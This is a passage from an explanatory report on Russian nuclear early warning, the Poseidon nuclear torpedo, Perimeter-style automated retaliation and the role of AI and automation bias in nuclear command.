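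Petrov's reasoning would not have helped much here, because Russian officers feared that the United States might explode a single warhead at high altitude to blind the warning radars before the main attack. The rocket's path gave them a better reason for doubt. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, includes a 1997 interview in which an officer from the warning system said that the trajectory led towards Spitsbergen and required no extraordinary action.

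Accounts are vague about how much time was available. The American arms control specialist Joseph Cirincione wrote that President Boris Yeltsin had "just a few minutes" to decide whether to launch. A Russian government newspaper reported in 2020 that the crisis lasted about half an hour. That would be slightly longer than the rocket's flight, which ended in the sea 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

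The main dispute is whether the alarm reached Yeltsin while the rocket was in the air. Yeltsin told journalists at the time that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time and had tracked the rocket with his generals from beginning to end. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agrees that the system activated automatically as far as the president's briefcase, but adds that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age.

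Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably got no further than the command centre of the early-warning army, and that officials may well have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Within two days, the newspaper Kommersant suggested that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was damaging the army's reputation. Officers in the warning service also had a motive, because they were trying to stop the Strategic Rocket Forces from taking it over and a dramatic alarm made them look useful. Podvig rated the danger at three out of ten.

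The evidence for a real-time briefcase alert is weaker than the many retellings suggest. Yeltsin was there but had reasons to exaggerate, and Podvig's view rests partly on conversations with people who knew the system. No public record settles the question. Cirincione also claimed that senior officers advised Yeltsin to launch, but the evidence for that is even weaker, since he introduced it only with "we believe".

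In 1983 a person corrected a mistaken computer, whereas in 1995 the equipment tracked a real rocket and people needed to know whose it was. Better signal processing might well have prevented the 1983 alarm, but it could not have supplied the missing letter about the 1995 launch. Chatham House notes that Norway and Russia still have no dedicated system for exchanging launch notices.

### The warning network today

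Serpukhov-15 remains one of two centres that receive satellite data; the other is near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East. Both pass processed information to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow, according to *Early warning*, an overview of the network on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

The current Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down and pick out a missile against the Earth, so they do not depend on the grazing view that caused trouble in 1983. But Russia has too few of them. It planned ten and had launched six by 2026. Russia had lost all of its older warning satellites by February 2015 and launched the first Tundra only that November, according to post titles in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*.

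Outsiders can only estimate from orbital data how many of Russia's early-warning satellites still work. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025) counted four in January 2024 and three in March 2025. In December 2025, *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) lowered the estimate to possibly one, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections. Podvig partly withdrew this a few days later in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), after other observers pointed out that four satellites were still transmitting radio signals and were shifting their orbits west together, which looked like a planned manoeuvre.

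Four working satellites could probably watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full ten. Podvig doesn't consider the shortage alarming in itself, since Russia relies on satellites less than the United States does. That is reassuring if Russia still waits for explosions before retaliating, but much less so if it has moved towards launch on warning, because its leaders would then lose either time or a second check on the warning.

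Russia's missile warning relies mainly on radars. The overview lists operational radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus, but Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), which Podvig posted in August, describes the status of several as uncertain. At Olenegorsk, the station that detected the Norwegian rocket, Russia has been building a replacement for a Soviet-era radar, and it is unclear whether either radar is operating.

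Ukrainian drones attacked the radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and apparently damaged both of its radars. More than two years later, Podvig did not know whether they were working again. Drones also reportedly attacked the radar at Orsk on 26 May 2024, but it is unclear whether they damaged it.

The loss of a radar is itself a possible sign of nuclear attack. In 1995 Russian officers worried about an attack that would begin by blinding their radars. Ukraine has now apparently disabled some of Russia's radars for reasons unrelated to a nuclear strike. If Russian officers lost a radar during a crisis with the United States, they would have one fewer sensor to help them work out which kind of attack they were facing.

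Ukrainian strikes on strategic bombers do not make a false alarm more likely, because bombers do not provide missile warning. The strikes do reduce the forces that Russia could count on after an attack, which might add to the pressure to act early, but the missiles in silos and on submarines matter more to that calculation.

### What the Russian military wants from AI

Russian military writers mostly describe AI as an assistant to commanders. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels. In the journals, AI's two main roles are to process and interpret sensor data and to recommend courses of action based on forecasts of how a battle will develop, including how fast troops will advance and how many they will lose. The commander formally still makes the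 decision and is responsible for it.

The Russian military rates its AI for images, sound and other signals at 6 to 9 on a nine-step scale of technological readiness, meaning it ranges from tested prototypes to equipment in use. It rates AI for analysing text, which higher-level decision support would need, at only 1 to 3. CSIS also stresses that public information gives a limited picture of what the forces have introduced into their command systems.

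The study is about conventional war, and its high ratings reflect uses such as drone targeting. Russian drones strike roughly 300 targets a day, so developers have plenty of real cases and soon find out whether a program was right. Missile warning also seems to suit the mature kind of AI, since it involves recognising patterns in radar and infrared signals, but the nuclear field lacks such cases.

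The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) is an annotated bibliography that draws heavily on Russian military journals. Notes on it from the study website Knowt list many examples from the Strategic Rocket Forces, though they may leave out qualifications in the original. Most of the examples are mundane. In 2015, researchers proposed an automated logistics model for mobile missile units, which they expected to make decisions 1.3 times faster and double the likelihood of orders getting through under nuclear attack or jamming. In 2018, others proposed a neural network to predict when missile-system components would wear out. They first tested it on air-conditioning equipment.

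Some of the equipment already guarding missile bases has more autonomy. According to the notes, Dym-2, a remote-controlled gun system with thermal cameras, protects launch sites for Yars and Avangard missiles and can operate autonomously. It could presumably fire on an intruder without a person deciding to, but it has no part in launching the missiles.

Russian officials describe missile warning as having an automatic first stage and a human second stage. Sergey Suchkov, the head of the main warning centre, cited a North Korean launch in March 2022. Radars and command posts detected it automatically, but personnel analysed the missile's flight and made the final decision on whether the detection was valid, as an extract in *Russian thinking on AI integration* confirms. The Don-2N radar near Moscow can track more than 100 ballistic targets automatically, but a person has to press the button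 to fire the missile-defence interceptors.

Russian specialists disagree about how much further to extend the use of AI. Andrey Zhuravlev, a lieutenant colonel, argues that people can no longer process the volume of radar imagery and that neural networks should do it. Yury Anoshko, who runs a company that works on radar systems, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults but wants people to make every decision based on warning data. He cited the film *Terminator* as a cautionary example. Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, describes the system that delivers launch orders as automated but not automatic, meaning that it needs human input. He also rejects the idea that AI will replace human duty shifts.

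Russia's future plans for AI are broader and vaguer. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst, writes in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that the country's armaments programme for 2027–2036 envisages AI in the strategic nuclear forces, air defence and command systems. Sokolov sees this as a reason to worry about experiments in nuclear command, but the programme could equally refer to maintenance or guarding. The defence contractor RTI has a contract to add AI to the National Defence Control Centre, which is under the General Staff. RTI's chief executive told TASS that the military wanted AI to help it make decisions and did not plan to delegate them.

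No public source establishes whether machine learning helps to classify launches in the warning centres today, or whether an officer there can see the raw data behind a classification. Stefanovich, a Russian arms control researcher, writes that the armed forces use or plan to use AI in missile warning and in the control of nuclear weapons, but does not say which. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, calls AI in Russian nuclear command only "likely".

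### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output even when there are good reasons to doubt it. It can lead a person to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a real danger because the machine has not reported one. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't solve this problem, since the human may approve whatever the screen shows.

A high reliability rating can mislead even a careful officer. Suppose that a warning system mistakenly reports a massive attack once every ten years, and a real one comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years there would be 100 false alarms and one true one, so an officer who believed every alarm would be wrong about 99 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the point holds whenever real attacks are much rarer than errors. Petrov doubted the system partly because he knew how badly it worked. The Soviet Union improved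 its filters after 1983, and better software reduces the number of false alarms, but it may also leave officers with less practice in doubting the system.

Human judgement has its own weaknesses. Saltini's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* says that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything" if the operator cannot conclude that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Petrov's conclusion depended on an assumption about American strategy. An equally sensible officer who instead feared a single blinding explosion, for example, could have confirmed the attack.

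People can also fail to use contrary evidence in front of them. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet radar operators who had been tracking an American spy plane picked up a Korean airliner instead. Chatham House recounts that the fighter pilot who followed it reported flashing lights, which a spy plane would be unlikely to show. The ground controllers ordered him to fire anyway. Humans made every decision that led to the shootdown, which killed all 269 people on board.

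Time pressure makes such errors more likely. A president woken by a missile alarm has no time to examine infrared images or ask how an algorithm sorted them. He would hear a conclusion that had already passed through software and several headquarters, each of which might have taken the previous one's approval as confirmation. If AI also forecast the damage and recommended a response, he would have only minutes to find a reason to reject the recommendation. He would still make the decision, but most of the reasoning behind it would have come from the machine.

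AI could also help, for example by checking an alarm against independent sensors and showing where they disagree. Its effect depends largely on whether designers build it to flag doubtful alarms or to speed up a response. For now, Russia's best protection against a false alarm is probably its old practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating, if it still follows it.

Even under that practice, the leadership can send the preliminary command before any explosion. An uncorrected false alarm could therefore loosen control over the weapons even if no missile is launched.

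## Poseidon: a nuclear torpedo that travels without a crew

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and no crew. Older sources call it Status-6, and NATO calls it Kanyon. A submarine would release it to cross an ocean and explode at an enemy coast. The last human decision could come days before the explosion, compared with about half an hour before impact for a ballistic missile.

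People would almost certainly order the launch and choose the target. It is unclear whether they could contact the torpedo afterwards or call it back. Russia says it has run Poseidon on nuclear power, but it probably hasn't put the weapon into service yet.

### Size, speed and warhead

Poseidon is far too big for an ordinary torpedo tube. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives its length as 24 metres, and Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, estimates its diameter at 1.5 to 2 metres. A compact reactor drives it. Hruby (2019), in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, names the Afrikantov design bureau, a subsidiary of the state nuclear company Rosatom, as the probable developer. President Vladimir Putin has said the reactor is 100 times smaller than those on submarines, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater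 drone was tested successfully*.

Lemmer calls the range practically unlimited, while Nilsen puts it at 10,000 kilometres. Either range would let Russia fire at the American coast from its own waters. The drawback is radiation, because a reactor this small leaves little room for shielding. Lemmer quotes Norway's head of intelligence as saying in 2021 that radiological accidents had already occurred.

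Estimates of Poseidon's top speed vary, and nobody has published a measurement. Dmitry Gorenburg of CNA, an American research group, told the Kyiv Independent that it could travel at around 100 kilometres per hour, or 54 knots. Lemmer considers 70 knots likely. Sutton (2019), in *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, thought that early reports of 100 knots were too high. He also rejected the idea that Poseidon travels inside a bubble of gas to reduce drag, as some rocket-driven torpedoes do, because it has the wrong shape and engine. Lemmer puts conventional torpedoes at about 50 knots, so Poseidon would be hard for them to catch even at the lowest of these estimates.

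But Poseidon probably can't be fast and quiet at once. Lemmer expects that it might stay below its top speed to reduce noise. Gorenburg said that it may be harder to detect than a crewed submarine but is "not silent or invisible". According to the news site Lenta.ru (2026), the Russian military commentator Dmitry Boltenkov said that when Poseidon travels slowly at depth, an enemy could detect it only by chance. Sources generally give its maximum depth as 1,000 metres.

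Estimates of the warhead's power range from 2 to 100 megatons. TASS reported 2 megatons in 2018, and Lemmer writes that most experts consider this the most realistic figure. Sutton calculates that even this would be 133 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Bryan Clark, a former US Navy submarine officer, doubted the 100-megaton figure in Warrior Maven's *Just how much of a threat is Russia's Status-6 nuclear torpedo?* He argued that torpedoes lack the space for ballast tanks, so such a heavy warhead would make it difficult to hold a steady depth. The 100-megaton figure may come from comparisons with the T-15, a giant Soviet torpedo that never entered service. In 2025 Putin said that Poseidon's warhead was significantly more powerful than Sarmat, Russia's newest intercontinental missile. He gave no figure, and since Sarmat can carry several warheads, it isn't clear what he was comparing.

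The claim that Poseidon could drown a coast under a radioactive tsunami is weaker still. A 1996 report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, which Lemmer cites, found that only about 5 percent of the energy of an explosion in shallow water goes into making waves. Gregg Spriggs, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, called the energy of a nuclear explosion "a drop in the bucket" compared with that of a natural tsunami. According to the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews (2026), calculations and modelling have repeatedly refuted the story of a giant wave hitting Britain. Sutton considers a wave unnecessary, because a nuclear explosion at a port would destroy the port anyway. Contamination is a more realistic danger. An underwater explosion near a city would produce heavy local fallout, and the wind would determine where it went.

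### From a television slide to sea trials

Soviet designers considered a giant nuclear torpedo early in the Cold War, when their other weapons could not reach the United States. Preliminary work on today's version began in the late 1980s or early 1990s, according to an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, translated by the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). In 2007 Russia launched Sarov, a test submarine with a hangar about 24 metres long. Sutton treats Sarov as good evidence that the project was real, because the navy had very little money for submarines when construction began.

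The public first heard of the weapon in November 2015, when Russian television showed Putin meeting military commanders and the footage included a slide about "Status-6". According to Izvestia, the slide gave the weapon's purpose as destroying important economic targets on an enemy's coast and contaminating large areas, leaving them unusable for a long time. Many Western analysts suspected that Russia had staged the leak. PISM's *Russia's Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, a paper from a Polish foreign policy institute, also reports a theory that Poseidon was cover for something else, such as a missile launched from the seabed or a drone that hunts submarines.

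The US Defense Department listed Status-6 among Russia's nuclear delivery systems in February 2018, and Putin announced the weapon on 1 March. Liang and Karamitsu (2025) write in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* that Putin justified it as a response to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted such defences.

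The test record since then is patchy. Kristensen and colleagues date the start of underwater trials to December 2018 and list an apparently aborted test in November 2022, the ejection of a mock-up in January 2023 and a possible further test that June. On 29 October 2025, while meeting wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital, Putin announced that Russia had carried out a successful test the day before. TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) quotes him as saying that a submarine had launched Poseidon with its starting engine and that the reactor had then run "a certain amount of time". He did not give the test's location or the torpedo's distance or speed.

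If the announcement is accurate, Russia can start Poseidon's reactor after launch, which is necessary for any long voyage. A short run would show little about whether Poseidon can navigate across an ocean, and nothing about whether anyone can communicate with it on the way.

The only carrier in service is Belgorod, a converted submarine 184 metres long that the navy received in July 2022. Kristensen and colleagues write that it can reportedly carry up to six Poseidons, whereas BlackSeaNews cites Russian data for only four launchers. Khabarovsk is the first submarine built from the start to carry Poseidon. Construction began in 2014 and the navy expected delivery in 2020, but Russia did not launch it until 1 November 2025. Barton and Plunkett (2025), in *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems*, quote the defence ministry's vague statement that its purpose is to use modern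 underwater weapons, "including robotic systems of various types".

Khabarovsk first went to sea on 17 August 2026. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* (2026) attributes the news to Russian military blogs. The shipyard published nothing about it. The Russian state news site Vesti (2026) ran the story two days later but attributed it to a foreign magazine. The submarine can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will join the Pacific Fleet in Kamchatka, probably in 2027. A sister ship, Orenburg, is under construction, and Russia plans a third.

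As of March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues did not believe Poseidon was operational. The original delivery date was 2027, but experts told Izvestia in October 2026 that tests were continuing, probably from Belgorod. They expected the first torpedoes to go on combat duty by the end of the decade. Even that may be optimistic, because Khabarovsk is already at least six years late.

### What "autonomous" means at each stage

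Journalists and officials often call Poseidon autonomous. It will travel without a crew, as a drifting mine does, but human control depends on which decisions people make in advance and which they leave to the vehicle.

Russian doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president, and the submarine's crew would have to carry out an order to launch Poseidon, though no public source sets out the procedure. People would have a larger role in this than in launching the silo missiles that Perimeter could fire without their crews. Belgorod belongs to the Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, a secretive force that, according to Lemmer, is separate from the navy and reports directly to the defence ministry. Outsiders don't know how a launch order would reach the submarine.

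People probably also set the target. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own. It would not need that ability to strike a city, because someone can enter the coordinates before launch.

Ships are harder targets because they move. The Russian defence ministry said in 2018 that Poseidon would also attack aircraft carriers and the ships around them. A carrier group sailing at 25 knots could be about 2,000 kilometres from its starting point after 45 hours, so the torpedo would need updated information from Russia or have to detect and follow the ships by their sound. Lemmer writes that both would be difficult without revealing the torpedo, and that some analysts therefore doubt the anti-ship role. If Russia chose the second method, software would have to identify the target's sound, and an error could sink a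 ship from a country outside the war.

Poseidon has to steer itself to its target, as ballistic missiles have done for decades. It has also been claimed to use AI to evade the ships and submarines hunting it. Horowitz and colleagues traced that claim to a 2016 Russian article and noted that Sutton disputed it, expecting Poseidon to take simple, reliable and fairly direct routes. Sutton's article gives further reasons to regard Poseidon as a torpedo rather than a roaming drone. A drone would need a buoyancy system, which the leaked drawing doesn't seem to show, and thrusters for slow manoeuvres. If Poseidon could roam the oceans by itself, Russia could also launch it from a pier instead of building huge submarines to carry it.

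Even if Poseidon could change course by itself to evade pursuers, a person would still have set its target. But this ability might make the torpedo harder to control, because its commanders would no longer know where it was or when it would arrive.

Contact with the vehicle is the least certain stage. Seawater absorbs radio waves, and those long enough to penetrate far below the surface carry very little information. To receive radio signals, a vehicle at 1,000 metres would have to come up, or trail an antenna or a buoy nearer the surface, and either would make it easier to find. Sound travels much better under water, but an enemy can hear it too. The Russian government has never said publicly which of these methods Poseidon uses, if any.

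Poseidon can be recalled only if it can receive messages after launch, and Lemmer lists recall among the open questions about the weapon. A torpedo that accepts no messages is safe from forged ones, but nobody can stop it. Accepting a recall order would require a receiver, which may fail or give a hacker a way in. Horowitz and colleagues point out that even cutting the link would not remove the risk of hacking, since someone could plant malicious software during maintenance.

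### Forty-five hours, or more than five days

Like Poseidon, a ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch, but the two weapons take different amounts of time to reach their targets. Lemmer gives a flight time of about 40 minutes for a missile from Russia to the United States.

A torpedo travelling 5,000 kilometres at 60 knots, or about 111 kilometres per hour, would take 45 hours. At 20 knots, a quieter speed of about 37 kilometres per hour, it would take 135 hours. The table also gives Horowitz and colleagues' estimates for real routes at 70 knots.

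| Journey | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 60 knots | 45 hours |
| 5,000 km | 20 knots | 135 hours |
| Barents Sea to New York | 70 knots | about 57 hours |
| Denmark Strait (between Greenland and Iceland) to New York | 70 knots | about 41 hours |
| Near Bermuda to New York | 70 knots | about 10.5 hours |

If a submarine released the torpedo at noon on a Monday, it would arrive at nine on Wednesday morning at the higher speed, or at three on Sunday morning at the lower one. Before it arrived, both governments might agree to a ceasefire. Russia might discover that the attack it was answering was a false alarm, since the 1995 scare over a Norwegian rocket lasted about half an hour at most. The president who gave the order might die and be replaced by a successor who wanted peace.

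Horowitz and colleagues argue that this could make a war harder to end, because Russia would be negotiating while a nuclear strike was already on its way. If Russia wanted to stop the torpedo but could not recall it, it could only warn the Americans and tell them the route. The Americans would have to believe the warning and then sink a weapon designed to be impossible to intercept. Evacuating the target city might be a more realistic use of the time.

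If Poseidon could be reliably recalled, however, its slowness would be an advantage, because leaders would have two days or more to change their minds. No missile gives them that long. Much of the human-control case against Poseidon therefore depends on whether it has a dependable recall system, which Russia has kept secret.

### Could it wait in the ocean for a signal?

Russian commentator Boltenkov told Izvestia that Poseidon could also lie motionless in the ocean on combat duty, then "come alive" and carry out its mission when it received a signal. Lemmer had earlier reported rumours of a seabed version, known as Skif, and noted that a special-purpose ship, Akademik Aleksandrov, might be able to place and recover it.

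There is no public evidence that Russia has done this. Boltenkov was speaking to a newspaper as a commentator, not describing a deployed system as an official. The same Izvestia article quotes experts who expect Russia to need more carriers so that one can always be at sea on combat duty. That would make less sense if the torpedoes could wait on their own.

The known design fits the idea poorly too. Clark notes that torpedoes are generally heavier than the water they displace, so they sink if they stop. Without a buoyancy system, Poseidon would have to rest on the bottom, probably in a container. If its maximum depth is 1,000 metres, it could do this only in the shallower waters around continents and islands. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which the Soviet Union joined, is also an obstacle because it bans placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast.

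A Poseidon left waiting underwater for a launch signal would need a receiver that worked for months without maintenance and a reactor that started reliably afterwards. The signal could arrive through a cable, which an enemy could cut, or a buoy, which someone might notice. It could also come from one of the very large land-based transmitters that navies use to reach submerged submarines, but an enemy would probably try to destroy these at the start of a war. Commanders would also need to know that the link still worked. If the torpedo answered test messages, it would risk revealing its position, but if it stayed silent, nobody ashore could be sure that it had received them.

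Safeguards against a false signal would matter even more than on a submarine. At a minimum, the torpedo should accept only a coded order that an enemy could not forge, and should reject a replayed recording of an earlier genuine order. Requiring separate codes from two officials would protect against a single disloyal or mistaken person. If the link failed, the torpedo should stay dormant. Designers could instead make it treat silence as proof that Moscow had been destroyed, but that would create a version of Perimeter without the crew in the bunker.

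Even a well-protected receiver can check only whether an order is authentic, not whether it makes sense. Soviet missile officers who received unexpected launch orders sometimes telephoned headquarters to check them, but a torpedo on the seabed would start its engine without any such call.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish vehicles that carry a weapon to its target from platforms that go on patrol and wait. If nobody is aboard a patrolling platform, they argue, its government has in effect handed the decision to start a nuclear war to communications links and onboard automation. A Poseidon fired from a submarine is a delivery vehicle, but one that waited for a signal would be much closer to an uncrewed patrol, even if a person still had to send the signal. An enemy could also find the waiting torpedo and its nuclear warhead. That would be a much more serious loss than the American stealth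 drone that came down in Iran in 2011, which Horowitz and colleagues say gave the Iranian government access to sensitive technology.

### Does it make nuclear war less likely?

Russia justifies Poseidon as insurance against American missile defences, which cannot stop a torpedo. Russian leaders who are confident that some weapons would always get through should also feel less pressure to fire early.

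Horowitz and colleagues accept the logic but expect the effect to be marginal, because Poseidon can't hit missile silos, command bunkers or cities far from the sea. This limitation matters more for fighting a nuclear war than for preventing one, since an American president would hardly find a first strike attractive if it meant losing New York and Los Angeles.

A more serious objection, reported in the Atlantic Council's *Russia's Exotic Nuclear Weapons and Implications for the United States and NATO* (2020), is that the United States and its allies are already vulnerable to Russian nuclear forces, so the new weapons would not change much. James Mattis, then the US defence secretary, made the same point in 2018. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, of which about 704 are on submarine missiles. Three carriers with six torpedoes each would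 add 18. Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military whom Lemmer quotes, wrote that improving existing weapons would have been "infinitely cheaper".

Supporters can reply that Poseidon is insurance against better American defences in the future, and that Russia has to start long before it needs the weapon because building one takes decades. But those defences would have to stop nearly all of several hundred warheads before the 18 torpedoes made much difference. Prestige and intimidation probably explain part of the investment.

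Poseidon also does not solve the problem of decapitation. A torpedo already under way would continue after the leaders died, but somebody must have launched it first. If the leaders died before giving the order, Russia would still need Perimeter or officers with authority to act without them.

Poseidon's slowness is some reassurance to Russia's adversaries. A government that wants to disarm its enemy has to destroy missiles before they leave their silos, and a torpedo that takes two days and stops at the coast is almost useless for that. Some analysts call Poseidon a third-strike weapon because it might arrive after the main missile exchange. Lemmer writes that it offers revenge more than strategic value.

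This reassurance has two weaknesses. Joshua Portzer, a US Navy officer whom Lemmer cites, has argued that Russia could use Poseidon in a surprise attack on a naval base such as Norfolk or San Diego. Such an attack could cripple much of the fleet, though it would not prevent American retaliation, since submarines at sea would survive. The delay also shrinks if the torpedo starts close to its target, and a Poseidon waiting a hundred kilometres offshore could arrive in about an hour. The ability to wait offshore, which Boltenkov praises, would therefore remove the best reason not to regard the weapon as a first-strike threat.

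Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the fear of a nuclear Poseidon attack on ships might make NATO more cautious in a crisis. But it might also lead the United States to promise a nuclear response, and then a single torpedo could start the escalation that both sides wanted to avoid. Lemmer suggests that some Poseidons may carry conventional warheads or none. An American crew that detected one could not tell what it was carrying.

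The vessels that carry Poseidon create another risk. Sutton expects the torpedo to change the priorities of American and British submarines, presumably because they will have to follow these vessels. In a crisis, a Russian captain who believed that an American submarine was about to attack might want to launch the torpedoes before losing them. Other nuclear weapons create the same pressure to use them or lose them, but with Poseidon the leaders might regret the launch for days before the torpedoes arrived.

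### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic nuclear forces, expired in early February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. A torpedo fitted none of these categories, so the limit would not have covered Poseidon even if the treaty had survived. But PISM had expected Poseidon to become an issue in talks on preserving the treaty, and the treaty's expiry removed an obvious occasion for the two governments to discuss the torpedo.

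New START had lost much of its practical value before it expired. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, and the last figures Russia supplied, for September 2022, showed 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers. In September 2025 he offered to respect the limits for a year after the treaty ended. The US government rejected the offer after the expiry, and Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw called the treaty a "bad deal". Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now. If it abandoned them, it could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by putting more warheads on existing weapons.

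That possibility makes Poseidon look even less necessary, since those extra warheads would far outnumber the torpedoes. But a military that can no longer inspect its rival's forces has more reason to plan for the worst, and militaries that do so tend to favour unusual weapons as a hedge.

No agreement now obliges Russia to disclose how many Poseidons it builds, whether it can recall them or whether it will ever leave one unattended. Inspectors under a future treaty could at least count the torpedoes on submarines, because the carriers are few and very large. Lemmer notes that Poseidon launch tubes were visible in satellite images of the Severodvinsk naval base in August 2021. Torpedoes on the seabed would be much harder to count, which is a good reason to ban the seabed version before anyone deploys it.

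## Does automated retaliation make nuclear war less likely?

A backup that guarantees retaliation can make nuclear war less likely if it convinces leaders under threat that they can safely wait. It can also launch by mistake, and it might tempt a government to make threats it would otherwise avoid. Nobody has the data to weigh these effects, because no country has ever retaliated through such a system. The case for a backup is fairly good if it works as Yarynich described Perimeter, with a switch that normally stays off and a crew that makes the final decision, but much weaker if it is a machine that would fire on warning data alone.

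### A reason to wait

The simplest argument for automated retaliation is that it removes the incentive for a decapitation strike. Such a strike works only if the victim's surviving missiles never receive an order to launch. If the order will go out anyway, the attacker gains nothing by killing the leaders and loses the people who could have agreed to stop the war.

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, both Russian sources for Thompson's 2009 article, said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, who might otherwise launch too early in a crisis. In *the dead hand*, Smith (2009) found this claim intriguing but called the idea of a launch without any human control truly terrifying.

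A leader who is told that missiles are on their way can mistakenly respond to a false alarm and start a nuclear war, or wait during a real attack and die before ordering retaliation. Fear of dying first pushes him towards launching if he has no backup. An automated retaliation system lets him switch it on and wait to see whether any warheads explode. If the alarm were false, like the one Petrov dealt with, there would be no explosions and the system would not launch.

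It is hard to tell how much difference this made. If Podvig and Khromov are right, the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions anyway, so Perimeter would only have made an existing policy more bearable. No Soviet leader is known to have held back a launch because Perimeter was on. Yarynich had also worked on the system, which gave him some reason to think well of it.

The restraint also depends on how much a leader trusts Perimeter. One with the doubts that Surikov described about Soviet communications and missiles might well have doubted Perimeter too, and launched early despite having it. If he trusted it completely, he might instead have taken more risks in a crisis, confident that his enemy could not disarm him.

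### Secrecy, errors and ways around the system

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. Slate applied this argument to the Soviet Union, because a secret machine can retaliate for an attack but not deter one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) took its title from the same scene and called it "truly bewildering" that hardly anyone knew about Perimeter. Thompson reported that the Soviet military had not told even its own lead arms negotiator about it.

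This is a good objection to the claim that Perimeter deterred the United States before Blair (1993) described it publicly. But it doesn't affect Yarynich's argument, because only Soviet leaders had to know about the backup for it to calm and restrain them. Today the American government knows the outline of the system, so Perimeter can probably deter it to some extent, even if outsiders can't tell whether the system is on or who is in the bunker.

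Errors are a more serious problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that a system like this could turn a single accident into a nuclear war. Slate asked whether an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Russia could trigger the system. The sensors would correctly detect such an explosion but could not identify who was responsible. A crew without working communication links could not find out either, and might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

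Defenders of the system can answer that an explosion alone is not enough to trigger it. A terrorist bomb in a provincial city would leave the General Staff alive and able to take charge. The worrying case is a bomb in Moscow during a crisis with the United States, when the system might be on.

AI could add further risks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of human "firebreaks", the points at which a person can stop a conflict from escalating.

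An adversary could also try to prevent automated retaliation. If it knew that the system shuts down while a link to the General Staff still works, it could leave one link intact or imitate one. It could also hack the equipment or attack the command rockets first. But its plan would have to work the first time, without a test, or it could lose its own cities. So a backup that would probably work is still a strong deterrent.

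CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the opposite danger, that an army could set off a dead-hand system by accident if it disrupts its enemy's sensors and networks too thoroughly. Armies that fight with AI will want to cause this kind of disruption. The risk might persuade NATO planners to leave Russian command links alone in a conventional war. But they would first have to know which links to avoid, and Russia has good reasons to keep that secret.

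Replacing the bunker crew with an automatic trigger would add little deterrence and would remove the last people who could notice a mistake. The officers might refuse to launch, so an automatic trigger would make retaliation more certain. But even with the crew in place, an attacker who thought there was a 50 percent chance of refusal would still face a 50 percent chance of losing most of its cities.

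### An invented example of a false launch

A simple calculation shows why several safeguards may protect less than they seem to. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that in a given year there is a 0.1 chance that someone switches the system on, and a 0.001 chance that its sensors then report a nuclear explosion that has not happened. The chance that all links to the General Staff are down at that moment is 0.01, and the chance that the crew then launches is 0.5. For a false launch, all four things must happen, so the probabilities multiply:

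0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million.

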